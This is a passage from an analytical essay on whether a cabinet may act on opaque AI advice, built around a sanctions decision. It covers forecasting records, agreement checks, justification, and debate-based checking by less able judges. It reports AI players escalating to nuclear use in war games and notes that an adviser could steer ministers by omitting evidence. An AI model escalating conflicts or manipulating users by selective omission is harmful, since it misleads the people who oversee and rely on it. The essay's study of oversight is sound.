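Buijsman also discusses the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that explanations are only a means to ends such as justified trust or the detection of discrimination, and that people can often reach those ends in other ways. She suggests that reliability can justify trust, and that tests of a system's results and training data can reveal discrimination. Buijsman replies that general reliability doesn't show whether a particular output is sound. A minister whose adviser is right four times in five can expect one mistake in every five recommendations, but she can't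 tell from that record whether the recommendation in front of her is a mistake. Krishnan could answer that other software can flag unusual cases, where mistakes are more likely. Buijsman accepts this, but such software can't tell whether the system has handled an unusual case sensibly or absurdly, while someone who knows the subject might be able to if she could see the reasoning.

### Why a reliable adviser may not be enough

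Even Durán and Jongsma think that justifying action takes more than reliability. A doctor may be right to believe a reliable algorithm's diagnosis without being right to give the treatment, because that decision also depends on what is desirable for the patient. They therefore want doctors to deliberate about the results.

This limit affects government advice more than medical diagnosis, because advice to "delay" goes beyond what is true to what should be done. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, their reply to Durán and Jongsma. The recommendation may depend on an assumption, hidden from both patient and doctor, about how much pain a longer life is worth. Advice to delay sanctions could likewise depend on a judgement about how many jobs at home to risk to put pressure on another state.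 A record of accurate predictions doesn't show that this judgement is right, or that ministers share it.

Coyle raises a related difficulty. An algorithm needs a precise aim, but many policies are compromises between people who want different things, so nobody states the aim precisely. An adviser can therefore be very reliable at something that ministers don't want. When the pandemic stopped British school examinations, the government used an algorithm to produce grades. To prevent grade inflation, it lowered many thousands of teachers' assessments, mostly in state schools in poorer areas. Nobody had announced that aim beforehand. If someone had, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. The government abandoned the results within days.

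A cabinet could avoid much of this problem by asking an opaque system only for forecasts. The system would estimate the results of acting on Monday, in six weeks or not at all, and ministers would decide which outcome they preferred. They would still be relying on forecasts they couldn't explain, but they could cite their own priorities when justifying the decision to the public. This fits Durán and Jongsma's view better than a bare recommendation does.

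It doesn't solve another problem that Véliz and colleagues raise, which is that reliability can lapse. They describe an algorithm that predicts serious cancer in patients from an area with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still overestimates the severity of cancer there, and its old record hides the fault. A sanctions adviser's record could go out of date in the same way if it came from years when no neutral country could supply machine parts, and now one can.

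### Are human advisers held to this standard?

Defenders of opaque advice say that critics demand more of machines than of people. Buijsman quotes the ethicist Alex London, who made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. London adds that too much faith in explanatory theories has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible in cancer cases, on the plausible theory that this would stop the disease returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London values trials that show whether a treatment works more than explanations of why it should.

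Cabinets already act on advice that can't be explained. A prime minister may trust a chief of staff's feeling that a policy will be unpopular, even if the chief of staff can't explain it. If ministers can act on that feeling, it seems arbitrary to forbid them to act on unexplained advice from an AI system that has been right more often.

Buijsman objects that London's examples concern treatments rather than decisions. A doctor may not know why lithium works, but she can say that she prescribes it because it helped other patients with similar symptoms and, ideally, because trials confirmed the effect. Yet a cabinet with a proven adviser could justify delaying the sanctions in the same way, by saying that the system's advice had worked out better than its own judgment in many similar cases. Buijsman's objection therefore succeeds against acting on advice without evidence, but it still allows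 people to follow an adviser with a good record.

Véliz and colleagues give a better reason to treat opaque algorithms differently from aspirin. Many of these algorithms change as they take in new information, while aspirin works the same way every year. Developers also replace their models often, so a cabinet that has tested one version for two years may then get its advice from another.

Governments also have ordinary reasons to treat human advisers differently. Ministers know roughly how people go wrong, can ask a colleague what is behind a hunch, and can dismiss someone who keeps misleading them. Sherman obeyed Grant because he knew and trusted him, as Hill and Blair observe. But personal trust can be badly misplaced, and governments rarely count how often their human advisers are right, so the charge of a double standard is partly fair. It supports tracking the accuracy of both kinds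 of adviser, but it doesn't show that either is reliable.

### How long the record has to be

Suppose ministers are willing to follow opaque advice once they are 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls below 5 per cent at the 59th trial, since

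0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.049.

The adviser therefore needs 59 trials without a failure, or 93 in total if it fails once. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, it needs 299 trials without a failure.

No leader faces 59 comparable crises. A prime minister who has followed the adviser through five crises without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent, at the same level of confidence. Even this assumes that the crises were independent and alike, that the adviser didn't change between them, and that everyone could tell success from failure. The last assumption is especially doubtful because, as Coyle notes, governments do little systematic monitoring of policy outcomes.

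Defenders reasonably reply that a government only needs an adviser that fails less often than the alternative, even if it fails more than 5 per cent of the time. If human advisers fail in 30 per cent of crises, nine successes in a row would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI system does better. But nobody has measured the human rate for decisions like these, and nine major crises are still more than many governments see. The test would also miss good advisers, because a system that failed in only one crisis in ten would have less than a 40 per cent chance of getting through nine without a failure.

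The same arithmetic applies to people, since no foreign minister has a record of 59 crises. Governments manage because they also listen to the minister's reasons, compare them with what others say and sometimes find a mistake. They need those reasons more when the record is short, and it is shortest for the rare decisions that matter most.

### Building a record from small forecasts

An adviser could instead build its record on hundreds of smaller questions. The advice to delay sanctions depends partly on whether two parliaments will vote for matching measures, and parliaments vote often. If a system makes 400 forecasts at 80 per cent confidence and its confidence is accurate, about 320 should come true, and luck will rarely move the total by more than 16 either way. Officials can count the correct forecasts without understanding how the system made them.

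Recent AI forecasting results are impressive. Researchers usually compare AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI and human forecasts, while superforecasters scored 0.081.

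By July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, was compared with the superforecasters in a statistical test that gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. The system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about novel events as well as a search through data.

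These figures have weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Hatch also objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that today's AI systems answer completely different questions from those the superforecasters answered. He writes for Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is sound. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

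People and AI systems answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on matters such as elections and wars. Humans took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Partway through the summer tournament, the same system was fortieth. Scott Alexander, the article's author, concludes that the best people and the best systems are too close to tell apart. Even that would be useful to a government, since one of the AI forecasts he bought took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters can take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

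It is less clear how far such a record applies to a cabinet's decisions. Alexander notes that forecasters have proved themselves mainly on simple, near-term questions, and that there is less evidence about long-term or very unusual events. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement is campaigning for, and they answered 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at. He may be right, but he reached that view after seeing an answer he disliked. Ministers could do the same unless they settled in advance which questions the record covers.

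Advice also requires forecasting the effects of a choice. To recommend a delay, a system has to predict what would happen if the cabinet waited and if it didn't, and the cabinet will do only one of them. A forecast such as "if the cabinet delays, the target will probably back down" can mislead, because governments may tend to delay when the target is already wavering. The forecast could then be accurate even if waiting made the target less likely to back down. Alexander describes the same problem in forecasts of how a party's possible candidates would do, and suggests asking the system directly for the effect of the choice. He concedes that there is no fully reliable way to grade its answer. A long record of accurate ordinary forecasts is therefore good evidence that a system can predict events, but weaker evidence that it can predict what a policy would do.

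### When several systems agree

Hill and Blair propose replacing explanation with two checks borrowed from artillery. Gun crews fire only when independently calculated firing data match. Similarly, instead of trusting a single AI system, commanders would have several separately developed systems analyse a problem, and would trust the advice more if it converged. Crews also watch where their early shots land and correct their aim. Hill and Blair would treat disagreement between the systems as a similar signal for humans to look for hidden biases, faulty data or unpredictable behaviour.

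The value of agreement between systems depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The table compares three possibilities.

| | Errors are independent | Each system shares 60 per cent of the other's errors | All errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% | 0% |
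| Both wrong | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% | 10% |

If two systems make independent errors, their agreement reduces the chance of a mistake from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If they share most of their errors, agreement reduces it by only about a third. Systems that share errors also disagree less often, so ministers might wrongly feel safer relying on them than on an independent pair.

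Language models from different companies are likely to share errors, since their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check on errors. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer.

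Krishnan argues, in a passage that Buijsman quotes, that a human and a machine that rely on different indicators are independent sources, so their agreement should raise confidence in the conclusion. If both rely on the same indicators, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true. She thinks that people can discover which indicators a system uses by studying its training data and testing it, without following its calculations. A government could do some of this testing, but it often can't study the training data, because developers don't disclose it.

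The check by agreement also conflicts with Hill and Blair's main reason for using these systems, which is to find strategies so original that no human would think of them. If only one of five systems finds such a strategy, the check will hold it back, just as a panel of conventional advisers would have held back Grant's plan. The cabinet could ask the other four to assess the strategy instead of devising their own, but then it would be relying on four more opaque judgements.

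Disagreement is the more useful of the two signals, since it at least shows ministers that something is wrong. But it leaves them with two unexplained recommendations and no way to choose between them. In Buijsman's view, people settle such disputes by asking each side for its reasons, and a list of the factors each side considered is a poor substitute. Artillery crews don't have this difficulty, because firing data have a correct answer and an observer can see where the shell lands. If a cabinet announces sanctions and they fail, it can't simply adjust them and try again, because the first attempt will have changed the situation.

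### Escalation that nobody could account for

A war game run by League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States shows how little users may know about an AI system's choices even when they control all the information it receives. AI players represented Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, and the game began with a military crisis.

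In the first version, the players chose their own goals, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, thinking this might raise the stakes, but the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

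The results surprised League and Dawson, because AI players in an earlier study by Kenneth Payne had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. Payne attributes such escalation to the models themselves. The researchers Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to training text that is full of threats and deterrence theory. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by the game cause it, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it set no goals at first and let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

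This small exercise shows how much a short instruction can matter. It doesn't show that AI advisers are warlike, and if anything the first two versions suggest the opposite. A cabinet that asks its adviser how to "win" the sanctions dispute may receive very different advice from one that asks how to manage it. If the adviser gives no reasons, ministers may not realise that their wording produced the difference.

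Supporters of opaque advice could reply that war games could supply the missing 59 trials. AI players can get through hundreds of games in hours, and League and Dawson propose a programme of such experiments. It would reveal a good deal about how a system behaves, including which instructions make it escalate. But success in a simulated crisis is evidence only about the simulation, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to check a simulation against. Tests on historical crises have a different flaw, because an AI system that recites history would score very well on them and still be of little use in a new crisis. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

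### When ignoring the adviser becomes irresponsible

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has described how a record good enough to settle these doubts could change what people expect of their leaders. Society gives officials wide discretion on matters of judgement because nobody can show that they have crossed a line. Similarly, a newspaper will fire a reporter who invents an interview but will usually keep one who selects facts to suit her own opinions, since people disagree about what counts as selective. If experience clearly showed that following certain AI advisers was wise, and anyone could see and confirm their answers, ignoring them would look less like an understandable mistake and more like falsifying accounts. Shulman imagines the COVID pandemic with AI advisers whose insight and reliability everyone accepted.

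Shulman's argument depends on better tests of AI judgement and progress in seeing inside the systems, which is a demanding condition. Some advice could meet it fairly soon. An AI system that forecasts hospital admissions every week during an epidemic can be checked a week or two later, so within two years it would have about a hundred results. If it had beaten every human team over that period, a health minister who ignored it ought to have to say why. Advice on sanctions is much further from meeting the condition, because the results are few and disputed.

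The change Shulman describes would also affect ministers who have good reason to reject the advice. Suppose a foreign minister hears privately that one of the allied votes has been delayed by a month. If voters regard rejecting the advice as misconduct, she may follow a recommendation she believes is out of date, because nobody will blame her for obeying it. A milder rule would require ministers to ask for the advice and to answer for any decision to reject it. This would make a proven adviser hard to ignore but leave the foreign minister free to act on what she has heard.

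## The case for explaining the decision and not the adviser

An intermediate position between the checkability rule and following opaque advice is that a government owes the public a justification for what it does, but usually not an explanation of its adviser's process. Both this position and the checkability rule let ministers act on grounds of their own, but the checkability rule requires that officials have tested those grounds. Supporters of the intermediate position ask that the grounds be good and that ministers be willing to defend them, but disagree about how closely ministers may follow the machine's advice.

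### Which decisions need reasons

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins 2019) is an early statement of the position. Technology companies and campaign groups were then calling for AI to be "explicable", and Robbins thought they had attached the requirement to the wrong thing, because the need for an explanation comes from the harm an action may do. He asks his daughter why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, so it would be odd to demand that children be explicable in general. Likewise, a bank's program can flag a card payment as suspicious without giving reasons, since the customer can confirm the payment.

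Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation, a stricter view than most later writers take. He sees a catch-22 in asking such systems for reasons. Suppose the sanctions adviser cites the allied votes. Ministers can judge whether that reason is acceptable only if they already know which considerations should decide the matter. But if they know that, engineers could write those considerations into an ordinary program whose rules anyone can read.

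In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) build on Robbins but reject the catch-22. They point out that a law school might know it should consider only applicants' grades and test scores without knowing how best to combine them. A cabinet could similarly list what matters for sanctions and still need help weighing those factors.

This is a good answer to Robbins, but it creates a difficulty for their own view. If the machine's contribution is the weighing, a justification that only lists the considerations leaves that contribution out. The omission hardly matters when every consideration favours delay. When the considerations conflict, ministers can truthfully cite the allied votes as a reason to wait or the risk of a leak as a reason to act now, but the choice between them depends on a weighting that nobody has explained.

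### Reasons that motivate and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues rely on a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. In their example, John donates blood because he thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and the donation service will test his blood. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

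A process explanation would have to give something like an AI system's motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to its output. Proponents of justification think current tools cannot do this for complex models. Popular tools fit a simple formula to the system's behaviour around a single case, much as a straight line can match a curve at one point and depart from it elsewhere. The explanation for one rejected loan applicant may therefore not hold for the next. A justification needs only normative reasons, the ones that count in favour of the decision, and people can supply these without looking inside the system.

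Supporters of this view rely mainly on an analogy with appeals courts. An American appeals court usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact and asks whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound, not whether she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the same ruling, and the judge herself may not know what led her to it. Parliament could review a minister's case for delaying sanctions in the same way.

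However, a trial judge has heard the witnesses and both sides, and she answers for her own opinion. A cabinet that receives "delay, 80 per cent" and tells officials to write the case is more like a court in which the judge announces a verdict and clerks who missed the trial write the reasons. An appeal also has a losing party with an incentive to find mistakes, and nobody is in that position before the cabinet acts on Monday. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. The equivalent here would be an adviser whose recommendations consistently favour one ally or supplier, and a good case for a single delay wouldn't reveal that bias.

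They expect a justification to be more than a plausible story. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it is harder to justify if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. If the hospital switches to treating the poorest first, it owes people an explanation for the change. Similarly, a cabinet that says it is waiting for two allied votes commits itself to explaining why if both pass and it still does nothing.

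Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a system that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They are sceptical of letting machines write the justifications, because data about what most people believe cannot establish what is right. Both conditions are hard to meet for sanctions. The adviser has no long record on comparable decisions to show that it is reliable, and a busy official can get a fluent justification from a language model in a minute instead of working one out.

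### Decisions that officials can explain without the system

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI system at all. Ministers should therefore avoid arrangements in which the system recommends a delay and officials approve or object, because the recommendation is then almost the same as the decision. Babic and colleagues would allow such an arrangement if the adviser were reliable and the delay defensible.

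Some of his arguments are for readers who care only about results. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, since the people who check its outputs often follow the wrong ones and reject the right ones. Opaque advice also makes mistakes harder to correct. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the inference has to see the inference, and asking for the data, as they could if they disputed a fact, isn't enough.

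After a failure, engineers need to know what to repair. Sometimes the fault is easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, presumably because of its shape and colour. Subtler faults are harder to find from outputs alone. Buijsman admits that explanations might help less than hoped, because engineers can do little to a faulty system except train it further. He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, this argument gives no reason to reject it.

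His procedural arguments apply even when the results would be the same. People should be able to put their case, plan around the rules that govern them and challenge mistakes. A government that publishes a system's aims and error rates lets people object to the system as a whole, but not to the reasoning behind a particular decision. These arguments fit a refused benefit claim better than advice to a cabinet, though sanctions also affect individuals, such as an exporter who stands to lose a contract.

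Buijsman doesn't want to ban opaque systems from serious decisions, and he describes three roles that he thinks avoid these problems:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce doubt. Clinicians then decide on the basis of tests they understand. A sanctions adviser could similarly suggest that analysts find out whether a neutral country can supply machine parts.
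- In a Swedish study of breast screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. It read the scans separately, and either reader could send a patient for further tests. A government could let a system refer a draft decision for a second look without letting it approve one.
- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help. Every refusal therefore has a person behind it who can explain it. A ministry could handle routine export licences this way.

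In each of these examples, either a further check follows the machine's output or the automatic decision favours the person concerned, but nobody can order a confirmatory test on a sanctions package. The sepsis arrangement also leaves the system more influence than it seems to. An official may be able to explain a decision entirely in terms of the questions her analysts investigated, without ever learning which questions the system failed to suggest.

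### An adviser that recommends nothing

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a design that would suit Buijsman's position. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, though his description made Bluster unappealing. Miller wants decision software to work like Prudence, an approach he calls "evaluative AI". He recommends it for rare, serious decisions where an accountable person has time to explore the options, and the sanctions decision fits that description well.

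The cabinet might receive something like this.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the full package on Monday | No delay for the target to hear about | Cuts off only a fifth of its imported machine parts and warns it to stockpile |
| Delay by six weeks | Two allied votes could raise the share to three quarters | News of the plan may leak, or a vote may slip |
| Announce a narrower package on Monday | Shows resolve and keeps other measures in reserve | Warns the target what may come next |

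Miller argues for withholding a recommendation because people fixate on it and stop considering alternatives. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on an initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that ministers should form their own view first and then ask the system for evidence against it.

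Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this design. They measured how strongly a piece of evidence *x* supports a hypothesis *h* by its "weight of evidence":

weight = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) / P(*x* if *h* is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose governing parties promise their support before 80 per cent of the votes that pass and 20 per cent of those that fail. A promise is then four times as likely before a vote that passes as before one that fails, so its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. If coalition partners object before 10 per cent of the votes that pass and 40 per cent of those that fail, an objection has a weight of about −1.4, and the two cancel out. Adding weights assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful when the promise and the objection come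 from the same negotiations. Officials can check the percentages only if they can see the earlier votes behind them.

In the experiments, laypeople judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI system's prediction with the evidence for it. The other two groups saw no prediction: one saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence on all three prices. The group with evidence on every price made the most accurate decisions. They also followed the system's mistakes less often than people who saw its prediction, though they were slightly more likely to miss its correct answers. This is encouraging, but the participants were predicting prices that could be checked against actual sales, while a cabinet has to choose a policy.

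Withholding the recommendation may also conceal less than Miller hopes. The model that Le and colleagues used can make a prediction by adding up the weights, and a minister can add them up too. If almost all the evidence on the page favours delay, she knows the system would have recommended it. The system can also steer her by leaving evidence out, so officials need to add their own.

Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort, that users may like it less, and that they may ignore the evidence as they already ignore explanations. It also leaves people to decide for themselves how much each outcome matters, which is probably right for a cabinet. The biggest drawback is that if the system is better than ministers at weighing the evidence, the government gives up the most valuable part of the system's advice.

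*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains draft instructions for AI developers. Under these instructions, a system recommends an option if the user asks for one and has supplied enough context. When the stakes are unusually high, the system may first question whether the user should decide so quickly, alone or with the information available. If asked to choose between Monday and a six-week delay, it might ask whether the cabinet has considered a narrower package and whether the trade ministry has seen the plan.

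Under the draft, the system should also be open about considerations the user didn't mention. In one example, a legislative aide asks which health bills to prioritise for a senator who wants bills that can pass and will please her state. The model answer recommends some on those terms, then separately raises a pandemic bill that meets neither aim but could matter enormously. This is better than quietly moving the pandemic bill up the list, though a user can't easily tell whether a system has done that too. By its own account, the note took only a couple of days to produce and its conclusions are very tentative.

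### Asking for more when more is at stake

Most of these proposals demand more explanation when the stakes are higher. Babic and colleagues wouldn't require a justification for each trade by a financial algorithm, but they would require one for decisions that involve scarce medical care or have very severe consequences. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a ruling. It also makes sense for a cabinet to consider how easily it could reverse the decision. A graded rule for a sanctions policy might look like this.

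| Decision | What the government needs before following the system |
|---|---|
| Which customs records to inspect first | A count of how often its earlier suggestions proved useful |
| Whether to delay the package by six weeks | A case that ministers will defend, and a stated event that would end the delay |
| Whether to seize the target's state assets | A case that officials built before they saw the system's choice, and a rival case for the best alternative |

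Grading decisions saves effort for those that need it, but whoever assigns the grades can get them wrong. Robbins gives the example of software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By his account, it detected 93 per cent of cases, against 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He says it can't cause harm, because an operator without it would have missed the same patients. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. Decisions that are trivial individually can also add up, as when five hundred export licences amount to a trade policy.

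A graded rule is also most demanding in emergencies, when officials have the least time. They could choose the more reversible option whenever nobody can make a proper case in time. For the sanctions, that probably means waiting, since the cabinet can announce the package later but can't easily withdraw it. In an epidemic, though, waiting may be irreversible.

Without such a rule, high stakes may not make people careful. In experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were much less willing to suspend judgement. Paying them for correct answers made them more likely to override the advice, but it didn't restore their willingness to admit they didn't know.

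### Finding reasons for a choice already made

Critics of this approach expect officials to adopt the machine's choice and then look for reasons to support it. Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, but reply that requiring them to justify decisions still forces those in power to say something that others can attack. They also see nothing wrong with writing a justification afterwards, because a good reason for an action is good regardless of who thinks of it or when.

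That reply works if the reasons show that delay is better than the alternatives, but works badly if they show only that delay has some merit, as most policies that reach a cabinet do. Suppose the adviser picks the better of two options 80 per cent of the time. Officials who know its choice can write a respectable case for it 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 70 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A respectable case then raises the chance that the choice is right from 80 per cent to only 84. If officials could write one for just 20 per cent of the wrong choices, it would raise the chance to 95 per cent. A justification is therefore less useful when mistakes are easier to justify, and fluent language models make them easier to justify.

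We can test whether a stated reason influenced a decision by asking whether the decision would change if the reason no longer held. If ministers would still delay after one of the allied votes slipped to week nine, that vote was not their reason. The cabinet could record beforehand which events would change its mind, and a parliamentary committee could hold the record in confidence if publishing it would help the target. This takes little effort, but it commits ministers to conditions they may have chosen badly.

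A stronger safeguard is to have officials build their case before they see the system's choice. If officials alone pick the better option 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent of the adviser's, an option that both favour is right about 90 per cent of the time. But officials and the adviser will disagree in 38 per cent of cases, and someone has to settle those. The work also takes longer, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may dismiss better advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first made less use of an AI system that was more accurate than they were. Miller reports that methods such as making people decide first slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice but didn't significantly improve their overall performance, and that participants liked these methods least.

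Alternatively, officials could see the recommendation while a second team, with equal time and staff, writes the best case for the main alternative. Ministers would then find out whether the argument for delay is better than its rival or only reasonable. This roughly doubles the work, so a government could do it only for its largest decisions.

Governments can also measure rationalisation directly by logging what the system recommended and what ministers did. If officials who have not seen the system's recommendations would reach the same conclusion 62 times in 100, but ministers who have seen them follow them 98 times, the ministers' written justifications are probably not restraining them much. To make this comparison, a government must have officials prepare some decisions without seeing the recommendation, and must let auditors see how often ministers followed it.

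## Which recommendations a less able person can check

All three positions depend on how well officials can check advice from a system that knows the subject better than they do, since even a cabinet that follows opaque advice would want to catch an obvious blunder. Officials don't have to be as capable as the system to check its advice. For example, someone who couldn't draw up a railway timetable can still notice when one puts two trains on the same track at noon.

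### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose a finance ministry wants a sanctions package that costs its own exporters less than £200 million a year and cuts off half of the target's imported machine parts. If 40 products could go on the list, there are about a trillion possible packages, so finding a suitable one may be very hard. Checking a package that the AI adviser recommends is much easier, because two analysts can add up its costs and the import shares. They don't need to know how the system found it or examine the other packages.

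The claim "no reply by the target would leave us worse off" is different because it covers every reply. A single bad reply would refute it, but someone has to find that reply, and a hundred harmless ones prove very little. Policy advice contains many claims of this kind that are hard to recognize. Calling a plan "the best option" means claiming that every alternative is worse, and calling it "safe" means claiming that nothing likely to happen would make it fail.

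AI systems also find some faults more easily when checking is their only task. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six language models American tax cases with contradictions planted in them, such as one statement that a couple files jointly and another that they file separately. When asked to calculate the tax, the four most accurate models gave the answer to the original case 63 to 76 per cent of the time, even though they could have declined to answer. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. A ministry could easily ask its adviser to check the sanctions file before asking it for a recommendation. But the experiment tested whether models notice faults in the facts they receive, which is easier than noticing faults in their own conclusions.

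### Nine hundred ways the plan could go

The case for delaying sanctions can be treated as a game of five moves. The cabinet waits. The target replies, perhaps by stockpiling machine parts or offering cheap gas to one of the allies. The cabinet responds, the target replies again, and the cabinet makes a final move, such as announcing the full package. Suppose the target has 30 possible replies at each of its two turns.

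Even if the adviser has fixed the cabinet's move in every situation, the game can follow 30 × 30 = 900 different lines. An analyst who needs 20 minutes to judge each line would take 300 hours, or eight working weeks, which is longer than the delay. If the cabinet also wanted to compare 30 options at each of its three turns, there would be 24.3 million lines.

An analyst with one day could judge about 22 of the 900 lines. If only one line ends badly, a random selection of 22 has about a 2 per cent chance of including it. A fault that rare might not matter much in an ordinary audit, but it could matter a great deal here because the target will be looking for the reply that defeats the plan.

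An important advantage of random checks is that a persuasive adviser can't influence them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If she randomly picks which requirements to check, she has a known chance of exposing a conflict, whatever the AI system tells her about the schedule.

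However, Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking, which limit how much checking is useful. Suppose the organiser rejects a schedule at the first fault she sees. She never misses a real fault, but she wrongly sees one in 2 per cent of sound entries. If a tenth of the entries in a bad schedule are faulty, it will pass 20 checks about 8 per cent of the time, while a perfect schedule will pass 67 per cent of the time. With 40 checks, the bad schedule will almost never pass, but the perfect one will pass only 45 per cent of the time. Rechecking each apparent fault would reduce this problem but take more time.

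Their theory also implies that a series of small checks can be reliable where one large check with the same total effort is not, provided the small checks are easy enough. This is plausible, but their simulations used only AI systems, so nobody yet knows how easy the checks have to be when people do them.

### Letting a critic choose the line

Officials could ask a second AI system to look for the worst line instead of choosing lines at random. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less able judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems, which would not need to debate after training. A government could also hold a debate about a particular recommendation.

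In the sanctions game, the adviser would make the cabinet's moves and the critic would make the target's, choosing the replies it thinks most damaging. The judge would follow one line of five moves and decide whether it leaves the cabinet better off. If an able critic has done its best and the line still ends well, the result is also evidence about the other 899 lines. Similarly, one game between two Go champions gives some evidence about an opening move, even to a spectator who can only count the score.

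Irving and colleagues make this more precise with ideas from the theory of computation. In their notation, adapted to this game, the adviser's claim is

∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ ∃*x*₃ *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, *x*₃).

*q* is the question, each *x* is a move by the cabinet, each *y* is a reply by the target, and *H* is the judge's verdict on a completed sequence of moves and replies. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, the cabinet has a first move such that, whatever the target replies, there is a second move such that, whatever the target replies next, there is a last move that leaves the cabinet better off.

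Their theorem concerns a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If someone shows this judge an answer and the evidence for it, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games of limited length, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP.

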